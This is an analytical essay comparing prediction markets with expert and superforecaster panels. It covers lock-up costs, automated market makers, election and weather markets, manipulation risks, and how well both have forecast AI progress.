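In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) treat a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. One of their examples is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a bet against it cost about 96 cents, a return of 4.2% for anyone who held it to the end. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between the price and the average payout grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days before settlement. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this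 pattern, depending on how they estimated it.

The analysis excludes markets whose prices later reversed sharply. This removes some favourites that went on to lose, so favourites look more underpriced than they were. Correcting prices for lock-up, the tying up of traders' money until settlement, also did little for accuracy. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it improved the Brier score only from 0.1070 to 0.1063. Lock-up seems to explain much of why near-certain contracts sell for less than a dollar, but very little of why distant forecasts are inaccurate.

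Exchanges have begun to pay interest on positions, which attacks the problem directly:

- **Kalshi** started in October 2024 at 4.05%. Kalshi's current rate is 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, for eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250.
- **Polymarket** pays 4% from its own treasury, but only in selected markets. Polymarket gives its reason as keeping "long-term pricing accurate".
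- **ForecastEx** contracts earn 3.13% on their market value when bought through Interactive Brokers.

If the position earns 3.5% interest and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, the price of the impossible event falls from about 14 cents to 4. If the alternative pays 4%, closer to the Fed's present range, the price falls to between 1 and 2 cents. All three rates can change, so a trader can't count on them for three years.

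Maresca tested interest payments in simulated markets where language models traded and the true probability was known. Without interest, lengthening the wait for a contract to resolve from four days to two years cut the share of traders' wealth in the market from 75% to 17%, but added only 0.72 points of bias. Interest removed about 83% of the effect on accuracy and brought the share back up to 62%. In some experiments, language models trade more rationally than people, so the small bias may not carry over to real exchanges. There isn't enough real data to check this yet, because few long contracts have started and finished since exchanges began paying interest.

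For central bank meetings, having money tied up until the market settles hardly matters. Karvetski's comparison of superforecasters with Polymarket had about 70 days of forecasts per meeting. At 5% annual interest, a 70-day wait lowers the price of a contract certain to pay $1 by 0.9 cents. A bias of one percentage point adds 0.0002 to the Brier score, far less than the superforecasters' lead of 0.024.

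### When research costs more than it earns

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an agency publishes a rule by June trades at 30 cents. A specialist could establish in three days of reading that the chance is about 60%. But few contracts are for sale, and $300 buys all those offered below 60 cents, at an average price of 45 cents. That is about 667 contracts with an expected profit of 15 cents each, or $100 in total. Most specialists can earn more than that in three days, so they reasonably skip the research and the price stays wrong.

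Attention can also be scarce in a busy market if most of the trading comes from people acting on hunches. Specialists should eventually arrive to profit by trading against them, but this takes time, and they have to notice the question first.

People notice upcoming events more easily when the dates are fixed. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, checked Polymarket prices one day before 208 unscheduled geopolitical events and 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks. Prices favoured the right outcome for all 51 decisions but for only 56% of the geopolitical events. The comparison puts the geopolitical markets at a disadvantage, because it includes only events that happened, and a low price can be reasonable the day before a surprise attack. A week before the US strike on Iran in February 2026, the contract for a strike by the end of that month traded at 20 cents and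 the one for a strike by the end of the year at 75 cents, so traders largely expected the strike but didn't know the date.

Attention to central banks therefore seems adequate just before a decision. If it is ever scarce, that is probably in the earlier weeks, when fewer people may be doing their own research.

### A program that always quotes a price

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed filling the gap in thin markets with an automated market maker. This is a program that will always buy or sell, so a trader doesn't have to wait for a counterparty. A sponsor covers its losses. The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the program has sold y contracts on "yes" and n on "no", the price of a yes contract that pays $1 is

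e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The price starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy yes. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the market's liquidity. With a larger b, it takes more buying to move the price. Raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs a trader

b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025), which also gives the sponsor's greatest loss on a yes-or-no question as b × ln 2.

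With b at 10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931. Moving the price from 50% to 51% takes 400 contracts and costs $202. A trader who knows the chance is 70% should keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents, which takes 8,473 contracts and $5,108. The trader makes $3,365 if the event happens and loses $5,108 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 0.7 × 3,365 − 0.3 × 5,108, or about $820.

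| True chance, if the price starts at 50% | Money the trader puts in | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $202 | $2 |
| 55% | $1,054 | $50 |
| 60% | $2,231 | $201 |
| 70% | $5,108 | $823 |
| 90% | $16,094 | $3,681 |

The program solves thin trading and pays for some attention, but it pays much more for correcting large errors than small ones. Correcting an error twice as large earns roughly four times the profit. The superforecasters' lead over Polymarket was equivalent to about two and a half points, and a correction of that size in this market, from 75% to 77.5%, would earn an expected $17. The payment also goes to whoever moves the price first, so a second specialist who does the same three days of reading and reaches the same 70% earns nothing.

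The program doesn't solve lock-up. On a question three years away, $5,108 in a deposit at 5% would earn $805, nearly offsetting the $823. A sponsor of long-range questions would also need to pay interest on positions.

The sponsor's loss depends on when trading stops. In *LOPMM* (2026), the loss is b times the logarithm of the winning outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. If trading continues until the answer is public, traders will buy the winning contracts until the price is nearly $1, and the sponsor will lose close to the full $6,931 on every question. If trading stops while the price is at 70% and that is the true chance, the sponsor loses $823 on average, which is what the informed trader expects to make. Closing the market shortly before a scheduled announcement therefore avoids paying people for reading the news quickly.

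A better opening price also saves the sponsor money on average, but it raises the greatest possible loss. Suppose the market opens at 10%, the true probability is 10%, and trading continues until the outcome is known. The sponsor loses $1,054 if the event doesn't happen and $23,026 if it does, for an average of $3,251. Adding outcomes also raises the possible cost. If a market has three outcomes, such as a rise, a hold or a cut, and opens with equal prices, the sponsor can lose 10,000 × ln 3, or $10,986.

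A smaller b lowers these costs but makes the price easier to push. Suppose the true chance is 50% and someone wants the public price to be 70%. That person must put in $5,108, the same as an informed trader, but expects to lose $872. A trader who knows better can then sell the price back down to 50% and expect to make that $872. Attempts to mislead therefore increase the reward for research, as long as someone is watching. With b at 1,000, the push would cost the manipulator only $87 on average, and correcting it would earn no more than that.

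Exchanges with order books can also buy liquidity from market makers. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, from March 2024, required participating firms to keep offers posted in certain contracts at certain hours.

### The randomised test

Atanasov and colleagues report that, in its third season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to an order book or an automated market maker. Both groups traded play money on the same 147 questions. The automated market maker's error score was 0.211, 14% lower than the order book's 0.245.

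The two markets were about equally active, with a median of 80 traders per question in the order book and 74 with the market maker, and about 300 orders per question in each. The difference in their scores seems to come from questions with few traders. The two designs scored nearly the same on questions with many traders, and the order book's worst results came on questions with fewer than 100. The relation is weak (a correlation of 0.17, p = 0.035), and traders chose their own questions, so the questions with few traders may have been unusual in other ways.

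Timing points in the same direction, since the order book lagged most early in a question's life and had almost caught up by the end. In an order book, a shortage of offers discourages trading, which reduces offers further, and the program breaks that cycle. But when Atanasov and colleagues measured time by days left before settlement instead of by the fraction of the question's life elapsed, the gap was about the same throughout.

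The program was not perfectly tuned either. For every question, the organisers used b = 250 on contracts worth $100. Buying 100 contracts moved the price from $50 to $59.87 and cost about $5,500, more than half of a trader's starting money. That may be one reason the elite traders' prices were too cautious the next season.

The polls earlier beat a market that used an order book, but they only tied one that used an automated market maker, so part of their apparent advantage over markets was an advantage over one market design. Kalshi and Polymarket both use order books, but their popular questions have far more traders than the project's did, so the result probably applies mainly to their thinly traded ones.

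### Heavy trading without better forecasts

Thin trading may not be the main problem, because the busiest of three platforms was the least accurate in 2024. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets, with over $2 billion in trades, during the last five weeks of that year's US presidential campaign. On the eve of the election, prices did better than chance in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had the most trading.

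The ranking overstates the differences in accuracy because the exchanges listed different questions. Polymarket had many contracts on questions such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would use a particular word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt was still more accurate. Among markets on similar questions, those with more trading were not more accurate.

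Kalshi disputed the study. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a company spokesman argued that calibration is the right measure of accuracy and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. This defence is weak because calibration doesn't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. Clinton replied that accuracy was not the paper's main point. Similar contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated, which suggests that traders were reacting more to one another than to political news.

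The evidence that thin trading and scarce attention weaken prices is fairly strong. On 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 election, the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract did not add up to $1, and the opportunities to profit from such gaps grew in the final two weeks. Fees and the cost of tying up money until settlement can explain small gaps, but not gaps that widen as settlement approaches, because that cost falls. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price move on one day tended to reverse the next. Nechepurenko gives an example from the Biden–Trump debate in June 2024, when the price of a Trump contract jumped 11 cents but was only 2 cents above its starting point four hours later.

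Aktuğ and Torul (2026), however, estimated where new information first entered prices across nine betting platforms in the same election, and attributed nearly 85% of it to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. But heavy trading can make a price react faster without making it more accurate, because the price also reacts faster to noise.

Volume figures can also overstate genuine trading. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the Polymarket contracts they studied as wash trades, which leave the traders' positions unchanged and carry no information.

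Prices can also be unreliable just before settlement. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Prices were well calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game. In the last ten minutes, ice hockey teams priced below 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much to exit them.

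Part of this pattern may come from measuring time backwards from the end of the game. If a losing team equalises late, the game goes to overtime, and trades made before the equaliser fall outside the last ten minutes. The trailing teams left in that window are mostly those that never recovered. A central bank announces its decision at a fixed time whatever the outcome, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern in markets on those decisions.

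### Large traders

Much of the evidence that markets forecast well comes from exchanges that cap individual stakes, such as the Iowa market and PredictIt. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, note that newer platforms allow positions of millions of dollars. In their simulated election market, a rich trader with a mistaken view shifted the price in proportion to the trader's share of all the money in the market. Other traders usually corrected the price, but the distortion was larger and lasted longer when they learned slowly or treated the price itself as a guide to the truth.

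Thin markets are the easiest to manipulate, because a modest sum is a large share of the money in them. Publicising a market's price may also be risky, since people who see it everywhere are more likely to follow it.

Manipulation is hard to recognise, as the best-known large trader of 2024 shows. According to DL News, a French trader known as Théo had about $42 million in bets on a Republican victory and at one point held more than 20% of the "yes" shares on Trump, who won. The bets raised the price, but nobody could have told from the price alone whether Théo was well informed, reckless or trying to influence the campaign.

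### Can these problems affect interest-rate futures?

Thin trading probably doesn't explain errors in fed funds futures for the next few meetings, because these contracts trade heavily and their prices respond to news at once. Nechepurenko notes that after a high inflation figure in April 2024, the probability of a June rate cut on FedWatch fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Contracts for more distant months trade less, so their prices could sometimes be stale.

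Lock-up matters even less for futures traders. They deposit a small fraction of the position's value and receive gains or pay losses every day, while the buyer of an event contract pays the whole price at the start.

The Fed also gets plenty of attention, since banks and funds pay economists to follow it full time. But even a trader who spots an error may have little reason to correct it. Suppose futures imply an 80% chance of a quarter-point cut and the true chance is 84%. Each contract is then mispriced by one basis point, or $41.67. A trader who buys one gains $208 if the Fed cuts and loses $833 if it doesn't, so the average profit is small compared with the risk. Someone who made this trade once per meeting and held it until the decision would need about 340 meetings, or 42 years of the Fed's schedule, before the average profit was twice its standard error.

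Some traders will still make such bets, since a large fund could spread its money over many of them, or sell before the meeting if the price moved toward its estimate. But they will probably bet less than they would if the profit were certain, so part of the pricing error can remain even in a market full of well-informed people. A panel member who thinks the chance is 84% can say so without risking any money.

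## Elections, weather and other questions where markets do well

Panels have beaten markets mainly on interest-rate decisions, which are few. Markets have done well on elections, the weather and economic statistics, in some cases across thousands of events. But they have usually been compared with statistical models, polls or public agencies. None of the comparisons below includes an elite panel, so none shows that a market would beat one.

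### A million forecasts against what happened

In 2026, Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University published a test of calibration in the journal PNAS, using 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (a play-money exchange) and Metaculus (a prediction poll that anyone can join). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects. The main finding, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is that events rated at p% happened about p% of the time. According to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, calibration appears early, when information is still scarce.

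NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli scientists tried to answer the question* (2026) reports that prices were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that later gains in accuracy came mostly from better discrimination between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. But the platforms' probabilities were consistently too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections.

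Gilead discussed how emotions distort security forecasts in *The researcher who checked a million bets*, an interview with Weisberg (2026). Lock-up may also contribute by keeping unlikely events with distant deadlines overpriced, but it can't be the reason on Metaculus, where nobody stakes money. The shortfall on elections is harder to explain. If a platform lists every candidate and the prices add up to $1, the average error is zero, because exactly one contract pays and prices that are too low for some candidates must be too high for others. A shortfall suggests that many of the questions covered only one side of a race, or that the prices for all the candidates in a race added up to less than $1.

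The study compares forecasts only with events, so it doesn't show that markets are more accurate than other forecasters. The pattern held across all four platforms, including the one with no trading, so polls seem to produce calibrated forecasts about as readily as markets do.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging forecasters by calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster may still fail to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Decker compared Brier scores instead, and found that markets beat the alternatives he tried in every area except sport, where bookmakers' odds were about as good. The alternatives that markets beat included a statistical forecast of combat deaths from Uppsala University. Prices on conflict can therefore be too high on average and still be more accurate than a model.

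Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, found a score of 0.025 for Polymarket a day before settlement. It cites scores of about 0.15–0.20 for superforecasters in the Good Judgment tournament, but notes that the tournament's questions were harder. The outcomes of many Polymarket questions were probably nearly certain by the last day.

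### The 2024 US elections

Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi with models that turn opinion polls into probabilities. They used trading data that Kalshi supplied, and scored the forecasts for every day Kalshi's contracts traded in the last month of the campaign. The scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale, where a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

| Contests | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
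|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 state and district contests | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | none |

Kalshi beat every poll-based model in the state and Senate races, including in each of the seven battleground states. Polymarket did about as well as Kalshi, and slightly better on the presidency.

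The national result is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most impressive, because it is a single event. Kalshi gave Trump an average of about 57% and the models gave him 50–51%. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models about 0.25. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent results would, since Trump won all of them and polling errors tend to be similar across states.

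The Senate races are better evidence, because both parties won some of them. But Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight was only 0.004 per race, or about 0.08 over all 19, and an eight-point disagreement in one close race could produce it. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what a trader would have earned by betting on each model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices. In the national race, the trader would have lost at least 92 cents of every dollar. In the Senate races, betting on The Economist's forecasts would have lost 7 cents per dollar, and betting on FiveThirtyEight's would have made 5 cents.

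Kalshi opened its House district contracts only six days before the election, and less than $10,000 per district changed hands. Its prices were more accurate than the forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's model in four of the 24 districts, and barely more accurate than a 50% forecast for every district. Trading on the model's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar before fees, but with so little money in each district, few people had a reason to look for mispriced contracts. Crane and Strumpf think that low volume hurt accuracy here, but concede that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck. Kalshi was also less accurate than the model on which party would control the House, a single contract that drew $424,000.

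*Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim et al., 2025) found that Polymarket predicted the 2024 presidential race better than polls did, particularly in the swing states. Polls are easier to beat than a forecasting model because they measure how people intend to vote rather than each candidate's chance of winning. A candidate with 49% support could have a 30% or a 60% chance of winning, depending on the size of the usual polling error and where the voters live.

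Two elections in October 2026 went against Polymarket's favourites. *Twice in three days* (Padova, 2026) reports that the exchange gave Bolsonaro high odds in Brazil, where Lula won, and three days later favoured Gadi Eisenkot to become Israel's prime minister. Israelinfo's *Millions of dollars in one night* reports that before Israeli polling stations opened, Polymarket priced Eisenkot at 56% and Benjamin Netanyahu at 27.5%, with more than $70 million in the main contract. The first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, and the odds reversed overnight.

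Two misses don't show that the prices were badly calibrated, since a 56% favourite should lose 44% of the time. It is more worrying that a few users held most of the money in these markets, according to research described in *Polymarket in the Israeli election* (Perl, 2026). The same research found that two accounts drove one contract from 0.7 to 6.65 cents. When holdings are this concentrated, even a $70 million market can reflect few independent judgements.

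### What a panel would have to show on elections

None of these election tests includes an elite panel, and a test on one year's Senate races would probably do little to show whether a panel or a market forecasts better. Suppose a panel and Polymarket forecast the same 16 races, and the panel's average Brier score is better by 0.015 on the 0-to-2 scale, for a total lead of 0.24. A 17th race could erase that lead if the panel gave the eventual winner 44% and Polymarket gave that candidate 56%.

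Senate races also share a national mood and a polling error, so a panel that was rightly more confident about one party would gain in many states at once. If the correlation between the panel's leads in different races were 0.2, the 16 races would provide only as much evidence as four independent ones.

Markets beat polling models in the 2024 elections, and superforecasters have beaten Polymarket on central bank decisions, but these results don't show that superforecasters would beat markets or models on an election. Polymarket and Kalshi had equally small leads over FiveThirtyEight in the 2024 Senate races, so a good model might also come close to an elite panel.

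### Tomorrow's high temperature

Every day, Kalshi offers contracts on the next day's high temperature in major cities. Each pays $1 if the high falls within a narrow range, such as 82–83°F. The market's forecast is the average of the ranges' midpoints, weighted by price. If 82–83°F trades at 25 cents, 84–85°F at 50 and 86–87°F at 25, the forecast is 84.5°F.

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares market forecasts for seven American cities with six public forecasts, five from the US National Weather Service and one from the European weather centre. The sample has 7,590 city-days, including 1,684 each from New York and Chicago. Even allowing for neighbouring cities that share the same weather, this is far more evidence than 25 central bank meetings provide.

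The Kalshi market opens at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the day before the day being forecast. An hour later, its root-mean-square error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F of the best public forecast, the Weather Service's National Blend of Models. The gap was 11% the next morning. Some public forecasts cover only the daytime high, while Kalshi settles on the high for the whole calendar day, but Crosier allowed for this.

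A trader can read every public forecast before betting, so someone who uses them well should do better on average than any one of them. Beating the best combination of all six forecasts is harder. Crosier built one for each city and day, weighting the forecasts by what had worked best up to then. The market's error was only 3% lower than the combination's at the end of the first hour, a difference of less than a tenth of a degree, and 4% lower that evening. The next morning it was 3% lower, which was significant only at the 10% level. So anyone who combines the free forecasts carefully can get most of the market's advantage. Crosier reports that a separate 2026 study by Brown found the same pattern in 24 places on another exchange, ForecastEx.

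Superforecasters have the same advantage on interest rates, since they can look at futures prices before answering.

The market helped most where the weather was hard to predict. Its lead over the National Blend was 10–16% from November to June, and 1–4% from July to October, when the public forecast was already within about two degrees. The market had no advantage in Miami, where cold fronts rarely arrive and the public forecast's error was only 1.6°F.

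Crosier also reports that the National Blend moves toward the market about four times as far as the market moves toward the National Blend, and concludes that traders already know what updates to the public forecast will tell them. The ratio exaggerates the difference. The National Blend moves 0.042°F for each degree by which the market differs from it, and the market moves 0.037°F for each degree by which the National Blend is revised. The ratio is about four because the market typically differs from the public forecast by 1.49°F, while a typical revision of that forecast is only 0.43°F. The accuracy figures are better evidence that traders add information to the public forecast.

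In forecasting economic statistics, markets compete with professional economists. Capital Spectator's *New Research Highlights Value Of Forecasts From Betting Markets* quotes the study of Kalshi by Diercks and colleagues, which calls the exchange's forecasts "comparable" in accuracy to the Bloomberg consensus of economists. Matching full-time forecasters may be more impressive than clearly beating polls.

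### What these questions share, and what committees lack

Most of the events in these markets repeat. Sport made up 95.5% of the 5,099 Polymarket questions and 92.2% of the 1,655 Kalshi questions that *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, screened. Frequent repetition lets traders find out quickly whether their methods work and makes small advantages worth pursuing. The futures trader who spotted a four-point error in the odds of a Fed cut needed about 340 meetings, or 42 years, to distinguish the profit clearly from luck. Someone with an equally good daily bet on the temperature in each of seven cities would get 340 bets in seven weeks, although bets on neighbouring cities would be partly the same bet.

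The answers also depend on information spread among many people. One trader may have a better way of correcting a weather model, and another may know a state's voters well. When a committee decides, the only information that isn't public is held by a few members who are not supposed to trade on it. The Norwegian officials who oversee the Nobel Peace Prize investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she was awarded the 2025 prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. If the buyers had inside information, the price became accurate only because somebody leaked the decision. A government that paid for a market on its own committees' decisions would give its officials a financial incentive to leak them.

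Markets on the weather and central bank decisions settle quickly, so traders tie up their money only briefly. A regulator may take years over a rule, and can postpone the decision or drop it, so traders can't know how long their money will be committed.

Central bank meetings and some other committee decisions attract plenty of traders. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's odds that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year reached 19%, then fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded by the time Scientific American published its article. Despite that volume, such declarations are so rare that traders had almost no record of how often an early scare leads to one. Most rulings by government agencies probably attract much less interest, so the House districts are a better guide to how a market on them would do.

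Adding money may not fix this quickly. Decker estimated the effect of extra money by following Polymarket traders who had won bets, largely through luck, and put their winnings into other markets. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker thinks people might still invest in better forecasting methods if they expected a market to stay large. For a sponsor, that would mean paying for many related questions over several years, so that a specialist who learned to forecast one agency's decisions could reuse the skill.

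## How well panels and markets have forecast AI

Panels have underestimated how fast AI would progress, and in the first scored test superforecasters underestimated it more than specialists did. Prediction markets on AI are small and often last only a week. Nobody appears to have scored an elite panel and a market on the same AI questions, so the panels' better record on interest rates is only indirect evidence that they would forecast AI better than markets. How useful that evidence is depends on what a government wants to know.

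### Four kinds of question

A government monitoring AI needs forecasts of official decisions, company actions, capability milestones, and accidents or attacks. All four are harder to forecast than the outcome of a central bank meeting, for different reasons.

| | Horizon | Past cases | Settling the answer | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate decision | Weeks, with a fixed date | Hundreds | A published number | A committee that is not supposed to trade |
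| Official decision on AI | Months or years, often with no date | Very few | Depends on the wording | Officials and the companies they consult |
| Company action | Weeks or months | A handful per company | The company can change the terms | The company's staff |
| Capability milestone | Months or years | Long runs of test scores | Clear for a test, disputed for anything broader | Laboratories with unreleased models |
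| Incident or rare harm | Years | Almost none of the worst kind | Disputed if AI was only one cause | Often nobody |

A US government order in June 2026 showed the wording problem with forecasting official decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The order would have answered a minister's question about whether governments would soon step in,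 but the forecast question is still open because Anthropic had already released both models.

Some forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. That date doesn't guarantee a decision the way a rate-setting meeting does, because regulators may go years without using a power.

Companies can drop a measure that people are forecasting. OpenAI publishes ratings of how dangerous its models are in several areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise each of four ratings. OpenAI raised three during the year and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so the question about persuasion could not be resolved.

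Broader AI milestones are harder to settle than test scores, and they give forecasters no trend to extend. One question from 2022 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. LEAP instead asks whether most of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists, so they are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

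LEAP asked forecasters how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. If such an event happens, both groups think there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two figures gives about 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters. There is little history to check these forecasts against, and people will often disagree about whether an event such as a power station failure was "AI-driven".

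### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these questions concerned AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

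| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (an exam covering many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were far from independent, since all of them depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which understates the chance of all four happening together. The table is closer to one bad surprise than to four, and one surprise at 10% doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. The table is stronger evidence that the experts understood the subject better than the superforecasters did.

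Such an error is large by the standards of the central bank comparisons. Scored as a yes-or-no question on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, the Olympiad result gives the superforecasters 1.91 and the experts 1.67. The experts' lead of 0.24 is ten times the superforecasters' average lead over Polymarket per central bank meeting.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, so superforecasters presumably did better than experts on the subjects other than AI. Neither group underestimated technological progress in general. Both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. The median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts, and the actual cost was $7.50.

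Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy a lot and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Any panel that a government pays to forecast AI test scores should at least have to beat the trend rule.

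### LEAP's forecasts against the outcomes

LEAP began in 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd compares this with a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054.

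A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with a solution in 2026, so that forecast alone is hard to fault. The shorter-range forecasts are more informative, and Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared several of them with the outcomes. The first two rows below use his own forecasts instead of the panel's. He was more optimistic than most members, so the typical forecast was lower than his.

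| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI passed the first two forecasts at least a year early and the third at least five months early. These are big errors for forecasts that looked less than a year and a half ahead. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

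The panel's forecast of AI progress on software tasks soon looked too slow. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length counted in hours of a human expert's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey wave opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

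A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in early April, that METR's measure was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If the 80% measure grew at that rate, it would reach 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours and thinks that is on track. The information needed for a better forecast was already public, so the panel erred in how it weighed the recent trend against the longer one.

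Todd explains some of his own early errors in the same way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in equal steps. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress would take a score of 10% to about 20%, but many people expect only 12%.

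Panels were better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They slightly underestimated how much work people do with AI's help, forecasting 4% of tasks by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 5.7%.

The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed forecast AI's test scores much more accurately. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, without testing their past accuracy. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

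| Measure, for the end of 2025 | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
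| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which helped people who answered late. Even so, this crowd's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was higher than the figure Todd gave, months later, for the end of 2026. A crowd of enthusiasts who follow AI closely can evidently beat a more distinguished panel at forecasting AI test scores. But the crowd was wrong by half on revenue, and it overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem (2% against an actual 0.6%). Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

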